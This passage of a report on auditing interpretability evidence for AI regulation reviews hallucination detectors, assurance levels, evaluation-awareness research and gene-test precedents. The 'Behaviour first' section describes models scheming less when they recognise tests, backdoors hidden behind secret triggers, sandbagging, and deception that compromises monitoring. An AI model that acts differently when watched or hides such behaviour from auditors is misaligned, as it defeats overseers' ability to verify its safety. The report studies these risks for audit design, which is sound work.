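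According to the July regulation, codes of practice don't create a presumption of conformity, though developers can rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. A developer's white-box evaluation under the code also doesn't replace the system provider's own evidence. For example, the developer may have tested whether its model can help with biological weapons, while the provider of a recruitment tool needs to know how well the tool ranks applicants.

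That provider may have no way to build an interpretability detector. Punzi and colleagues examine recruitment systems that use third-party models at several stages and find that downstream providers can struggle to get the technical information they need to show compliance. A company that reaches a model only through an online interface usually receives text and perhaps word probabilities, but no activations. The Act requires the provider and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access needed for full compliance, and the July regulation added fines for breaking this rule. Since the high-risk requirements don't call for an account of internal units, a supplier could argue that it doesn't have to provide activations, though the provider would have a stronger case for getting them if its safeguard depended on them.

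## How auditors weigh evidence from inside a model

Neither the AI Act nor its unfinished standards explain how to judge evidence from inside a model, so an assessor has to use the assurance profession's general rules. The main set is ISAE 3000, which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board revised in 2013 and which covers assurance engagements other than audits of past accounts. It requires an auditor to obtain sufficient and appropriate evidence before reaching a conclusion. Sufficiency refers to the quantity of evidence and appropriateness to its quality, which means its relevance to the question and its reliability. Reliability depends on where the evidence came from and how the auditor got it. An auditor needs less evidence when its quality is higher, but more evidence doesn't make up for poor quality.

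### A score, a list and a diagram

Suppose the supplier of the medical alarm claims that it catches at least 90% of hallucinated answers. A detector score is the easiest kind of evidence to judge, because the auditor can count the cases. To be 95% confident in the claim, the auditor needs 29 hallucinated answers with no misses, or 46 with one miss. At the Llama model's error rate, finding 29 hallucinated answers means checking about 140 answers. The score is relevant if it describes the alarm at its working threshold, on the kind of questions the hospital's staff ask. It is more reliable if the auditor chose the questions and ran the alarm than if the supplier sent a spreadsheet. In both cases, errors in the labels limit its reliability.

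The amount of evidence behind a list of selected neurons depends on how many times the analyst repeated the selection on different samples and how many random sets of neurons they compared it with, not on the number of answers. The list is relevant only if the supplier claims that these neurons carry or cause the hallucinations. An auditor can make this evidence more reliable by repeating the selection independently.

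A circuit diagram needs to be reproduced across the settings analysts might choose as well as across prompts, because defensible settings can lead to opposite descriptions. A circuit for choosing "Mary" over "John" is evidence only about that task on prompts like the ones tested, and a provider would need a further argument to connect it to anything a customer cares about. The diagram is also less reliable if the provider tried many settings and submitted the tidiest result, and the auditor can't tell from the diagram whether that happened.

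Relevance is the hardest of these to check, because a feature labelled "transparency obligations" looks relevant to an audit of those obligations even if it has nothing to do with the case.

### Evidence from the wrong case

In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, a workshop paper from July 2026, Seunghyun Yoo tested whether an auditor would notice internal evidence that belonged to a different case. The auditor, a language model called Qwen 2.5 7B, had to read a passage from a law or policy, such as the EU AI Act or China's rules on recommendation algorithms, and write a structured report on who must do what. It had to cite evidence for each finding and was told to treat the passage as the final authority.

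Yoo paired each of 60 passages with ten kinds of evidence package, producing 600 reports. Some packages held only surface evidence, which was key sentences from the passage with notes. Others held internal evidence recorded as a second model, Gemma 2 2B, processed the passage. The internal evidence included active autoencoder features with their labels, words predicted from the model's middle layers (the logit lens), changes in the output when Yoo pushed the activations in a chosen direction, and short written guesses at what the activations meant. A hybrid package combined surface and internal evidence.

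For the control, Yoo gave the auditor a complete package of internal evidence from another passage, in the same format and without mentioning the swap in the instructions. Human reviewers wrote reference answers for all 60 passages before seeing any reports, then scored the reports for four of the packages on a scale of 1 to 5. The table gives the average scores. Grounding measures how well a report ties its claims to the text, and a high misuse score is bad.

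| Evidence given to the auditor | Correctness | Grounding | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence | Citations per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 | 3.87 |
| Internal | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 | 10.13 |
| Surface and internal | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 | – |
| Internal, from the wrong case | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 | 9.65 |

The auditor cited evidence from the wrong case almost as often as the right evidence, and all 60 of those reports got the worst possible score for misuse. Yet 39 of them scored at least 4 for correctness, because the auditor could still read the passage. The auditor warned of weak evidence in only three of those 39. An automatic check that every cited entry exists in the package would have passed all 60 reports, and a supervisor who checked only whether the conclusions sounded right would have passed most of them.

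Adding surface evidence to the correct internal evidence brought grounding back to 4.50 but reduced misuse only from 2.50 to 2.13. The hybrid package was also the largest, with about 23 items against 20 for internal evidence alone, so its better grounding may come partly from its size and not only from including the passage's key sentences. Yoo never combined surface evidence with internal evidence from the wrong case, so the experiment offers no tested way to prevent the most worrying failure, an auditor accepting irrelevant evidence.

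The scores deserve some caution. In the wrong-case condition, the usefulness scores have exactly the same distribution as the correctness scores, shifted down by one point, and all 60 reports based on internal evidence alone got a 4 for usefulness. Independent judgements are rarely that regular, so the reviewers may have applied something close to a formula. The perfect 5.00 for misuse is also partly a matter of definition, since any use of evidence from another case is misuse. The citation counts support the main finding and don't depend on the reviewers.

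A separate test shows how little the internal evidence could have supported. Yoo looked for the place where Gemma distinguishes an obligation from a permission. The method, activation patching, takes a prompt altered so that the model favours the wrong answer, and copies in one internal state from the original prompt. If *m* is the model's preference for the right answer, the recovery is

$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{altered}}}{m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{altered}}}.$$

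If the preference is 2 on the original prompt, −1 on the altered one and −0.4 after patching, the patch recovers 0.6 of the lost 3, or 20%. Yoo found about this much recovery at the best location, layer 7 at the last word of the prompt. The effect vanished when the prompt was framed differently, and the main result comes from only six pairs of prompts. The auditor freely cited broad labels such as "transparency" and "accountability".

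Two features of the design limit how far the results apply to audits of AI systems. First, the passage alone determined the right answer, so a small model's feature activity while processing it was unlikely to add much. Internal evidence is more directly relevant in an audit of a model's own behaviour. Second, the auditor was a small language model, and a human expert might have spotted the swap. An assessment body could easily test this by putting a neuron list from another model into a file and seeing whether any of its staff object.

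### Behaviour first

If auditors are this easily misled by internal evidence, one response is to put it second. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, take this position for audits of the most capable models. Their concern is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. They define the evaluation differential as

$$\mathrm{ED} = P_T - P_D,$$

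where *P*<sub>T</sub> is how often a behaviour occurs in test-like conditions and *P*<sub>D</sub> is how often it occurs in conditions like ordinary use. In their example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and the developer claims a rate of at most 10% in use. If being tested suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, ED is −0.20 and the real rate is 25%, so the model passes the test and the claim is false.

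An average score over a mixed set of tests cannot show whether a model behaves differently in test-like and realistic cases. If the set is split evenly between the two, a model that behaves well only in the test-like cases gets the same average as one that behaves well half the time in both. The auditor has to run matched tasks in the two settings and compare the results.

Vishwarupe and colleagues rank four layers of evidence in this order: the difference in behaviour, the model's own remarks that it may be in a test, internal signs that it recognises one, and experiments on which cues cause the change. They put behaviour first because safety claims are about what a model does, and because an outside auditor can measure that through an ordinary interface. A method centred on internal evidence would make the auditor depend on the developer's cooperation. They still think internal evidence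 can be the most informative layer about mechanism if the method has been validated for the property under audit. For example, a probe validated on trivia errors wouldn't qualify as evidence about deception.

Developers have started to use internal evidence in their own safety work. Lan and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the developer's published report on the model's tests, as a practical use of steering. Vishwarupe and colleagues give more detailed figures, also from Anthropic. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the model wrote that it suspected it was being tested in about 9% of transcripts from one evaluation. In separate research, Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder to look for internal signs of the same suspicion. The signs appeared in about 26% of problems from a well-known coding benchmark and 16% of cases in a test of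 destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations.

Vishwarupe and colleagues describe no random-feature control or outside check for these figures. The rate in real conversations is a partial baseline, because it shows that the tool doesn't flag everything. But everyday conversations also differ from coding problems in subject and length, so real coding work would be a better comparison. The research also didn't measure whether the model behaved differently when the signs were present. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion about behaviour from the internal signs alone. They would suspend any claim that the low rate of destructive actions holds in real use until someone tests the model under realistic conditions.

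Their approach needs the least access, but it depends on how well the auditor can imitate real use. A model might detect cues that people miss. Some tasks exist only as tests, and for those they classify the claim as undetermined. Rare triggers are a harder problem. If a model misbehaves only when it sees a secret phrase, and neither set of tasks contains that phrase, the measured differential is zero. The backdoor probe that Barez and colleagues describe found such cases without examples of the trigger, which is a good reason to keep internal evidence available even if it ranks second.

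### Internal features as the basis for certification

In *Can We Trust AI in 6G?*, Jiang, Huang and Wang (2026) give internal evidence the central role. They argue that mobile networks should certify AI functions partly on their internal features, because two functions can pass the same output tests for different reasons. One may follow the network's technical rules, while the other relies on a pattern that happened to hold in its training data and may fail later.

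Jiang and colleagues' main example is handover, in which a network passes a phone from one cell to another. The technical specification says that a network should consider a handover when the neighbouring cell's signal exceeds the current cell's by a set margin. Jiang and colleagues turn such rules into short programs that label each situation true or false. Unlike the labels in most detector studies, these don't depend on human judgement or on another language model.

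Certification then has two steps. The auditor first finds autoencoder features that are active when a rule's condition holds, then removes them to see whether this changes the relevant decisions more than removing random features does. The damage must also be concentrated on decisions that the rule governs. Once the function is in use, a third step checks every decision. If the condition holds but its features are inactive, the audit flags a shortcut, even if the decision is correct. If the features are active but the decision goes against them, the audit flags a failure to act on the rule. The network can log these cases or block the decision and fall back on conventional software.

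Jiang and colleagues tried the first two steps on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model they had adapted to answer questions about recorded network signals.

| Features removed | Tasks | Accuracy before | After removal | After removing random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All those linked to a rule or concept, last layer | All held-out tasks | 59.2% | 4.2% | 46.8% |
| The 58 linked to handover | Handover tasks | 96% | 0% | Changed by under 2 points |
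| The 58 linked to handover | Other tasks | – | Fell by 8.5 points | Changed by under 2 points |

This evidence supports an intervention claim much more strongly than the hallucination studies do, because the effect is large, exceeds that of a random control, and appears mainly on the intended tasks. The random figure in the first row averages only three draws, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 40 points.

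The control may be weak, though. Jiang and colleagues chose random features from the same layer but don't report matching them for activity. At the first layer, only about 300 of the dictionary's roughly 8,000 features were active. If the random sets came from the whole dictionary, most of their features would have been inactive, so removing them would be a weak test.

An accuracy of exactly 0% also needs explaining, because a model that had only lost the idea of handover should still guess right occasionally. Removing the features may have prevented the model from producing the required answer at all, regardless of how it reached that answer. The features would then matter for writing the answer, but not necessarily for following the rule. Reading the model's outputs would help settle this.

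The share of features linked to the rules was also a poor sign of competence. Across eight models, it stayed between 45% and 52%, even in two models that answered fewer than 10% of the tasks correctly. The adapted model got only 59.2% of the tasks right, so its handover features are not a good enough reason to put it in charge of a network.

The approach requires access to activations before deployment and, for the third step, during every decision. An operator that buys AI functions from several suppliers would need all of them to agree to provide this access. Only decisions covered by a rule with linked features can be audited, and 3 of the 15 concepts had no linked features. A model could also activate the right features while deciding on some other basis, which the runtime check would miss. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest repeating the removal test on recent traffic.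 They haven't yet measured how often the runtime check flags decisions on real traffic, or how often those flags are wrong, so an operator can't judge whether blocking flagged decisions would help or harm the service.

### Grading interpretability claims

Lan and colleagues focus more on who checks internal evidence than on where it ranks. They start from two studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how the same kind of small network works. A third study later found that each was partly right and that differences in method had made their results impossible to compare. Both had passed peer review, and nobody relying on either would have known there was a problem.

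As a remedy, Lan and colleagues propose continuous review on a public platform, where researchers could post replications, failed attempts and criticisms at any time. The platform would record what each claim depends on, down to a single chart in another paper, so that it could warn everyone relying on a result if that result were overturned. Patterns in these discussions would become written guidelines. Lan and colleagues want the guidelines to set only minimum requirements, and they warn against treating a completed checklist as proof of quality.

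They also sketch how software might grade a claim. For the claim that a circuit is minimal, meaning it contains nothing unnecessary, a program would compute a score between 0 and 1 from evidence such as how much performance drops when each edge is removed, then convert the score into a grade from A to E. Such a grade would be easy to use, but it would describe only the property graded. A circuit could earn an A for minimality even if a dozen other equally minimal circuits explained the behaviour just as well.

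In their most useful example, which is invented, a hospital uses a model to decide whether a patient's description suggests a heart attack, and researchers claim to have found the components responsible. The auditors confirm that the altered prompts are realistic, rerun the experiment with fresh seeds and get similar results. Then they notice that the researchers measured only the probability of the word "urgent". When they instead measure the gap between the model's scores for "urgent" and "non-urgent", several components have no effect or the opposite effect, so they reject the claim.

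For example, suppose a model gives "urgent" and "non-urgent" a score of 1 each and everything else a combined score of 2. After the usual conversion to probabilities, "urgent" gets 21%. If changing a component lowers the score for everything else to 0, "urgent" rises to 42%, but the medical decision is no clearer because "urgent" and "non-urgent" still have equal scores. In ISAE 3000's terms, this evidence is reliable but not relevant, so repeating the experiment would reproduce the number without exposing the mistake.

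This kind of review requires the model, code, data and random seeds. Researchers routinely share these for open models, but companies rarely do for the models they sell. A public platform could therefore establish that a method works in general while nobody outside the company checks its use on a particular product. The platform could also miss errors that most of the field shares. Lan and colleagues present the scheme as a proposal for debate and haven't yet recruited the users it would need.

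Lan and colleagues expect regulators to draw on such guidelines because current rules require results without specifying methods. For example, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has told lenders that if they refuse credit because of someone's spending behaviour, they must identify the specific behaviour, but Lan and colleagues describe such rules as neutral about how to find it. State AI laws can also leave methods open. California's SB 53 of 2025 requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but doesn't prescribe what kind of evidence those third parties should collect.

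### Assurance levels and agreement between auditors

The auditor's access also limits how much confidence a conclusion deserves. Assurance standards distinguish limited from reasonable assurance, and Brundage and colleagues extend the idea to companies that develop the most capable AI by proposing four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Access to the model | What the audit could still miss | Estimated cost |
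|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Interface to several versions, with word probabilities and visible reasoning | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Partial ("grey-box") access to key systems | Problems in systems not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Full ("white-box") access to all models | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
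| AAL-4, very high | Ability to inspect weights, training data and deployment settings, with tamper-evident logs | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, which includes no access to model internals, as the starting point for frontier AI generally. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors might use some access to internals to investigate whether a model is deliberately underperforming in tests. Comprehensive interpretability research appears only at AAL-3. In January 2026, they thought that level might become feasible in early 2027 if significant investment began soon. The kind of certification Jiang and colleagues propose would need access close to AAL-3, while the behavioural comparison in *The Evaluation Differential* could start at AAL-1.

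Brundage and colleagues also consider how to provide access without exposing trade secrets. Auditors could work on the company's premises or in a secure computing environment that lets them run tests but not copy the model. A tool of this kind has been tested with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, though only on small systems not in commercial use. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference if a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors can.

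A higher assurance level makes it harder for a company to deceive the auditor, but it doesn't make a weak method valid. An AAL-3 team with complete access to a model's weights could still report 500 "hallucination neurons" that perform no better than random ones. Brundage and colleagues address this better in their separate requirements for rigour, where they want auditors to check that a test measures what it is meant to measure, and to register their questions, metrics and success criteria before seeing results.

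They also propose measuring whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence (inter-rater reliability) as an indicator of audit quality. Yoo measured this kind of agreement on a small scale in the experiment with wrong-case evidence, comparing two reviewers' scores for the same reports on 20 of the passages. The reviewers gave identical scores only 48–56% of the time, depending on the question, but were within one point at least 91% of the time. Weighted Cohen's kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, was 0.88 for misuse of evidence but only 0.25 for correctness.

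The low figure for correctness is partly because most reports got a 4 or a 5, so chance alone would produce a lot of agreement. The high figure for misuse is probably due in part to the design, because a quarter of the reports used evidence from the wrong case and were easy to tell apart from those with surface evidence only. Reviewers might agree less about a feature that is loosely related to a finding, which auditors are more likely to face.

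When the evidence comes from inside a model, whether two auditors agree also depends on what the second one repeats. Brundage and colleagues want other auditors with the same access to be able to reproduce the key steps of an audit and reach similar conclusions. Auditors who report agreement should therefore state whether the second auditor reran the first one's code or selected the neurons afresh, and whether they agreed on the alarm's recall or on which neurons were selected.

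## Whether a detector with unstable units can still pass assessment

Suppose a supplier submits a hallucination detector that reads 500 neurons, and an assessor finds that a second run of the selection method picks mostly different neurons. There are two reasonable views of how much this matters.

On one view, unstable units don't matter if the detector is frozen, meaning that the supplier fixes its units, weights and threshold before validating it and doesn't refit it afterwards. A frozen detector is a formula that turns activations into an alarm, and its error rates on new cases would be the same if the supplier had chosen those same units at random. Another run would have produced a different detector, but the assessor is only being asked to approve this one.

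On the other view, instability invalidates the evidence whenever the supplier relies on the neurons themselves or replaces them. If the supplier claims in the file that hallucinations arise in 500 particular neurons, an equally good run would contradict that claim by selecting different ones. A hospital that explains an alarm by pointing to particular neurons has the same problem. If the supplier refits the detector after each model update, the results in the file describe a detector that is no longer in use.

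Even on the first view, the freeze has to come before the test, as the AI Act's split between validation and testing data implies. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) shows why with an artificial dataset. Half of the dataset's points lie in a region where both labels are equally likely, so no classifier can be right more than about 75% of the time in the long run. Yet the best model scored 78.2% on the 2,000 test points, because it was selected from thousands using those same points. The score served only as a reference point for comparing models.

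### Breast-cancer tests with unstable gene lists

The same problem arose in medicine two decades ago, in tests that use gene activity in a tumour to predict whether breast cancer will spread. Each patient had thousands of measurements, and many carried overlapping information. In 2002, researchers at the Netherlands Cancer Institute ranked genes by how strongly they correlated with the outcome in 78 patients, and kept the top 70. Their list became a commercial test called MammaPrint. Other teams published lists that also predicted well but shared very few genes with it.

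The teams had used different patients, equipment and methods, any of which could explain the mismatch. In *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer* (2005), Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues removed these differences by rerunning the Dutch method on the Dutch data, changing only which 77 of the 96 patients they used to choose the genes. Two lists of 70 genes shared 33.7 on average, even though the groups behind them had at least 58 patients in common. When they used bootstrap samples to imitate independent groups, the lists shared only 12.2 genes, a Jaccard overlap of about 0.10, compared with fewer than one gene for random lists.

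Of the 5,852 genes in the analysis, 1,234 correlated with the outcome. The strongest correlations were between 0.3 and 0.5. With 77 patients, each of these had a typical error of about 0.1, so swapping a few patients was enough to push a gene out of the top 70.

Ein-Dor and colleagues built classifiers from successive blocks of 70 genes down the ranking and found seven that did as well as the top block, including one made of the genes ranked 701 to 770. Each test set had only 19 patients, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest advantage for the top 70. Such an advantage wouldn't undermine their conclusion that the top 70 genes may predict well but are not necessarily the main candidates for drugs to target.

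It isn't clear that more patients would make the gene list stable. Follow-up work by Ein-Dor and others estimated that a stable list would take thousands of samples. Jacobovic (2017), in *Are Thousands of Samples Really Needed to Generate Robust Gene-List*, argues that this estimate may be too high. It rests on assumptions that can conflict with other common assumptions, he argues, and the method used to check them misses severe violations.

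Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011) later added the random baseline in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*. They compared each of 47 published gene signatures with 1,000 random sets of the same size, and 28 of the 47 were not significantly better than random. A signature of the effects of laughing after a meal predicted survival at the usual 5% significance level, as did more than 90% of random sets with over 100 genes.

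Most of the signal came from how fast the tumour's cells were dividing. The activity of 58% of all genes tracked this rate, so almost any large set of genes picked it up, much as 500 random neurons pick up the hallucination signal. Removing the known cell-division genes from one signature didn't remove the signal. Venet and colleagues concluded that a signature's predictive success doesn't show that the biology behind it drives the disease. They also wrote that their results have "no bearing" on whether a signature is useful in the clinic.

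*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer*, which defends its own signature, objects that the laughter signature and two other unrelated ones had weak effects, with hazard ratios of 1.8 to 2.4. (A hazard ratio of 2 means that deaths occur twice as fast in one group as in the other.) It also objects that Venet and colleagues tested those three on only one group of patients and counted a correlation in either direction as a success. The objection about direction is fair, since a real signature has to specify which direction means higher risk. But Venet and colleagues repeated the comparison of the 47 published signatures on a second group of patients, and even fewer of them beat the best random sets there. A hazard ratio of 2.4 is also not obviously weak, since MammaPrint had one of 2.32 for the spread of the cancer in the study that led to its US approval,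 though in different patients.

### What the US regulator examined

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared MammaPrint in February 2007, two years after the paper by Ein-Dor and colleagues. Innolitics, a medical-device consultancy, reproduces the decision summary on its page *MAMMAPRINT*. MammaPrint compares a tumour's 70-gene profile with the average profile of 44 tumours from patients who did well, and gives an index from −1 to 1, where 0.40 or below means high risk. The manufacturer, Agendia, had fixed this threshold before the independent study that the FDA relied on, which covered 302 patients from five European centres.

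In that study, 90% of low-risk patients and 71% of high-risk patients were free of distant spread after ten years. In an earlier series by the signature's developers, the figures were 87% and 44%. The gap between the groups fell from 43 points to 19. Differences between the patients may explain some of the drop, but an assessor who had only the developers' series would have expected the test to perform much better.

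The FDA also looked at how much the index varied when laboratories repeated the measurement. Agendia had measured two control samples more than 100 times each over a year, with a standard deviation below 0.03. When three laboratories measured the same four tumours, the results for one ranged from 0.399 to 0.476, on both sides of the threshold. The test has a borderline zone for such cases, and the laboratory remeasures any tumour that falls in it. The clearance covered a single laboratory in Amsterdam and identified the scanner by serial number.

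The summary contains no comparison with random genes and no check on whether other patients would have produced the same 70 genes. Neither was necessary for the intended use. Agendia was making a detection claim, which the FDA tested, and doctors could use the result only as one sign of a patient's outlook, alongside other clinical information, and not to choose a treatment.

The FDA's *Gene Expression Profiling Test System for Breast Cancer Prognosis* (2007), guidance issued that May, applies the same approach to similar tests. Manufacturers should submit data from the final device and algorithm, and validate them on new patients from at least three geographically separate sites. They should report how common the outcome was, because the predictive values depend on it, and show that the test adds something to what a doctor already knows from the patient's age and the tumour's size and grade.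 That existing knowledge is also a baseline, and a more useful one for a detection claim than random genes. For a hallucination alarm, the equivalent baseline would be the model's confidence in its own output, or the type of question.

The FDA reviewed later changes even when the genes stayed the same. Agendia returned to the FDA to use fresh tissue instead of frozen. Another review covered patients aged 61 and over, although the device hadn't changed, and one in 2020 covered a new scanner. The FDA treated the tissue, the patients and the equipment as part of what it had cleared. Judging a test by its performance is stricter in this respect, because the evidence covers only the conditions under which the test was evaluated.

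### Where the comparison with gene tests fails

The precedent supports the first view, but language models change in ways that genes don't. A gene is the same gene in every patient, and MammaPrint still measured the same 70 genes in 2020. A neuron's number identifies it only within one model, so if the supplier moves its assistant to a new model, neuron 4,146 in layer 16 is unrelated to the neuron with that number in the old model. Further training keeps the numbering but can change what a neuron responds to, in which case the detector's frozen weights apply to a signal they were never fitted to.

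Inputs also shift faster. The mix of tumours in a population changes slowly, but the questions hospital staff ask can change within a week, when a new drug arrives or someone edits the prompt template. Such shifts can make a detector much less accurate. The exam-trained Llama detector lost most of its advantage over chance on a different kind of medical question.

A supplier can revalidate a detector far more often than Agendia could revalidate its test, because a clinician can often check an answer in minutes, whereas it took five to ten years to learn whether a patient's cancer had spread.

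A supplier can refit a detector after an update and still have sound evidence if it tests each new detector on fresh cases before using it. Reusing the same test set every time would gradually turn it into development data. The supplier could also validate the refitting procedure. If it runs the whole procedure 59 times and every resulting detector meets the required performance, it can be 95% confident that at least 95% of such refits would, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. This holds even if the neurons differ every time, but the 59 refits have to resemble the ones that will happen later. Resampling data from today's model doesn't show how the procedure will work on next year's.

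### Equally accurate detectors that disagree

Freezing a detector fixes which one the assessor tests, but an equally good detector might still have given a particular patient a different result. Many models can have similar overall accuracy and still differ on individual cases, which researchers call predictive multiplicity.

With only two possible outputs, two detectors disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If *e*₁ and *e*₂ are their error rates and *e*₁₂ is the share of cases that both get wrong, the share on which they disagree is

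$$D = e_1 + e_2 - 2e_{12}.$$

Two detectors that are each 90% accurate can disagree on up to 20% of cases. They disagree on 20% if they share no mistakes, 18% if their mistakes are unrelated, and none if they make all the same mistakes. An assessor can't tell which is true from the accuracy figures alone.

*Comparison of risk classification between EndoPredict and MammaPrint* compares the two gene tests on 40 tumours. Both tests put half the patients in the high-risk group, but MammaPrint and the version of EndoPredict that includes clinical information agreed on only 75% of patients. The other ten patients received different risk classifications depending on the test.

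A preliminary trial called OPTIMA ran five tests on the same tumours. *Incorporating clinicopathological and molecular risk prediction tools to improve outcomes* reports that the tests disagreed on the risk category of 60.6% of the tumours. Some of the disagreement comes from different thresholds and from some tests having three categories instead of two. Guidelines now discourage doctors from running several of these tests on one patient, because the extra results cause confusion. *Comparative survival analysis of multiparametric tests* still cites large trials that support using the tests to guide chemotherapy, though it calls the reports of disagreement "disquieting" for doctors and patients.

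Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the EU AI Act requires providers to report how well a system performs for individuals. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to give the degrees of accuracy "for specific persons", and Article 13 has similar wording for the instructions for use. The researchers propose measuring this performance by how much equally good models disagree.

That reading is stretched. Both provisions continue with "or groups of persons", which the paper replaces with an ellipsis, and Article 13 adds "when appropriate". A provider could reasonably respond by reporting accuracy by age group or sex. This is also the more natural meaning, since a single yes-or-no prediction for one person is either right or wrong. Frohnapfel and colleagues describe their approach as one possible way to comply, and accept that they ask more of deployers than the Act does. Their argument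 also fits a recruitment tool better than a hallucination alarm, which is applied to answers rather than people.

Their measure is useful even without a legal duty behind it. Take a set of models whose accuracy is within some margin of the best one, and let *n*₁ and *n*₀ be the numbers that predict "yes" and "no" for case *x*. The conflict ratio is

$$c(x) = \frac{\min(n_1, n_0)}{n_1 + n_0}.$$

If 130 of 200 detectors flag an answer and 70 don't, the ratio is 70/200, or 0.35. The maximum is 0.5, when the detectors split evenly. For a whole dataset, Frohnapfel and colleagues report the share of cases whose ratio is above a chosen level.

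In the study, models had to differ in their training data as well as their settings to come close to the true level of conflict. In the artificial dataset, 10,000 models trained on the same sample mostly agreed with each other, even on points whose labels were a coin toss. Training 200 models on bootstrap samples came much closer to the true level. Small sets also came close on real data. For a dataset of US criminal defendants, 500 decision trees disagreed on 48% of the people, compared with 52% for a complete set of more than two million trees.

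Those percentages include every person for whom even one model's prediction differs, so they make the disagreement sound worse than it is. In two of the experiments, the margin also admitted models up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best, which was only about 78% accurate. An assessor of a safety alarm would want a much narrower margin. A low conflict ratio doesn't show that a prediction is right, because all the models may make the same mistake.

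For a detector, the calculation takes little compute. A probe on 500 neurons has only 501 numbers, so a supplier could store 200 alternatives in the space of a small image and run them all on activations it has already computed. A doctor could then see which alarms the alternatives disagree on. But if the product displays these disagreements, the alternatives become part of it, and the supplier has to freeze and validate them too.

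### A frozen alarm in a hospital

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to answer clinical questions, and a supplier offers an alarm for hallucinated answers. The supplier freezes the set of 500 neurons the detector uses, along with its weights and threshold. It also records the model version, the prompt template, the numerical precision and the point in the answer where the detector reads the activations, because changing any of these could alter the result. It then collects new questions from three hospitals, where clinicians label the answers without seeing the alarm's output.

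The alarm catches 90% of hallucinated answers (its sensitivity) and flags 5% of correct ones. These invented figures are much better than the medical Llama detector's. In routine use, 2% of the assistant's answers are hallucinated. The share of alarms that are correct is then

$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.02}{0.90 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.98} = 0.27.$$

Out of 10,000 answers, 200 are hallucinated, and the alarm catches 180 of them. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 correct answers, so staff see 670 alarms, of which 27% are correct. If the supplier had tested the same alarm on exam questions with a hallucination rate of 21%, as in the Llama study, it could have truthfully reported that 83% of alarms were correct. If the alarm had the real Llama detector's false-positive rate of 33%, about 5% of alarms in this hospital would be correct.

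The alarm needn't be disqualified because only 27% of the answers it flags are hallucinations. Staff check about four flagged answers for each hallucination they find, whereas checking answers at random would take 50. The FDA cleared MammaPrint even though only 22% of the patients it labelled high-risk had their cancer spread to distant parts of the body within five years. Overall accuracy would be a poor guide here, because an alarm that never sounded would be right 98% of the time, compared with about 95% for this one.

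The supplier might offer a stricter setting and report no false alarms in 300 correct answers. The true false-positive rate could still be about 1%. If the rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 300 answers is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. This is the 95% upper bound, and it is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. At a rate of 1% and with unchanged sensitivity, the detector would raise 98 false alarms for every 180 correct ones, so more than a third of its alarms would be wrong. The bound also assumes that the 300 cases are independent. If the supplier wrote them by rewording 30 questions, the bound could be far too low.

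Sensitivity takes more work to measure because hallucinations are rare. Measuring it to within about 4 percentage points takes about 200 hallucinated answers, which means labelling about 10,000 answers if 2% are hallucinated. The supplier could label fewer by adding questions that the model often gets wrong, as long as it measures sensitivity and the false positive rate separately and uses the hospital's own hallucination rate to calculate the share of alarms that are correct. The added hallucinations would have to resemble the ones that occur in practice.

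Suppose a second laboratory repeats the neuron selection and gets a mostly different list, with the same sensitivity and false-positive rate. That is no reason to reject the detector, but the two versions could flag very different answers. Each catches 180 of the same 200 hallucinations, so they must share at least 160 correct alarms, but their false alarms need not overlap at all. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would share only about 187 of the 670 alarms each one raises. Detectors that rely on the same signal would probably agree much more than that, and the supplier can check by comparing them.

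The new list affects what the hospital can say. The hospital can say that the alarm sounded because these neurons were active, since the frozen detector calculates its output from their activity, but neither list supports the intervention claim that their activity caused the model's mistake. The hospital's explanation to a doctor or patient should therefore include only the alarm's error rates and the reasons for doubting the answer itself, such as a missing source.

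After installation, the hospital can track how often the alarm sounds, which requires no labelling. It should sound about 67 times per 1,000 answers, and chance alone would usually keep the count between 51 and 83. A count outside that range is a reason to investigate, but the alarm could become much less sensitive without the count leaving the range. If sensitivity fell by half, to 45%, the expected count would drop only to 58. The hospital therefore also needs to label a sample of answers regularly, including some that the alarm didn't flag.

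### What a file should contain

The table below lists the evidence needed for each kind of claim. It is a synthesis of the studies and rules discussed so far, and no regulator or standards body has adopted it. A provider that makes only a detection claim needs only the evidence in the detection column.

| Evidence | Detection claim | Localization claim | Intervention claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent test data | New cases from the places of use, collected after the freeze; sensitivity and false-positive rate with intervals; share of correct alarms at the expected error rate | Cases that played no part in choosing the units, including some from another source | New cases of the behaviour, plus unrelated tasks to reveal general damage |
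| Baseline | Output confidence, question type and other cheap predictors | Several hundred random sets matched for number, layer and activity | The same change made to matched random units |
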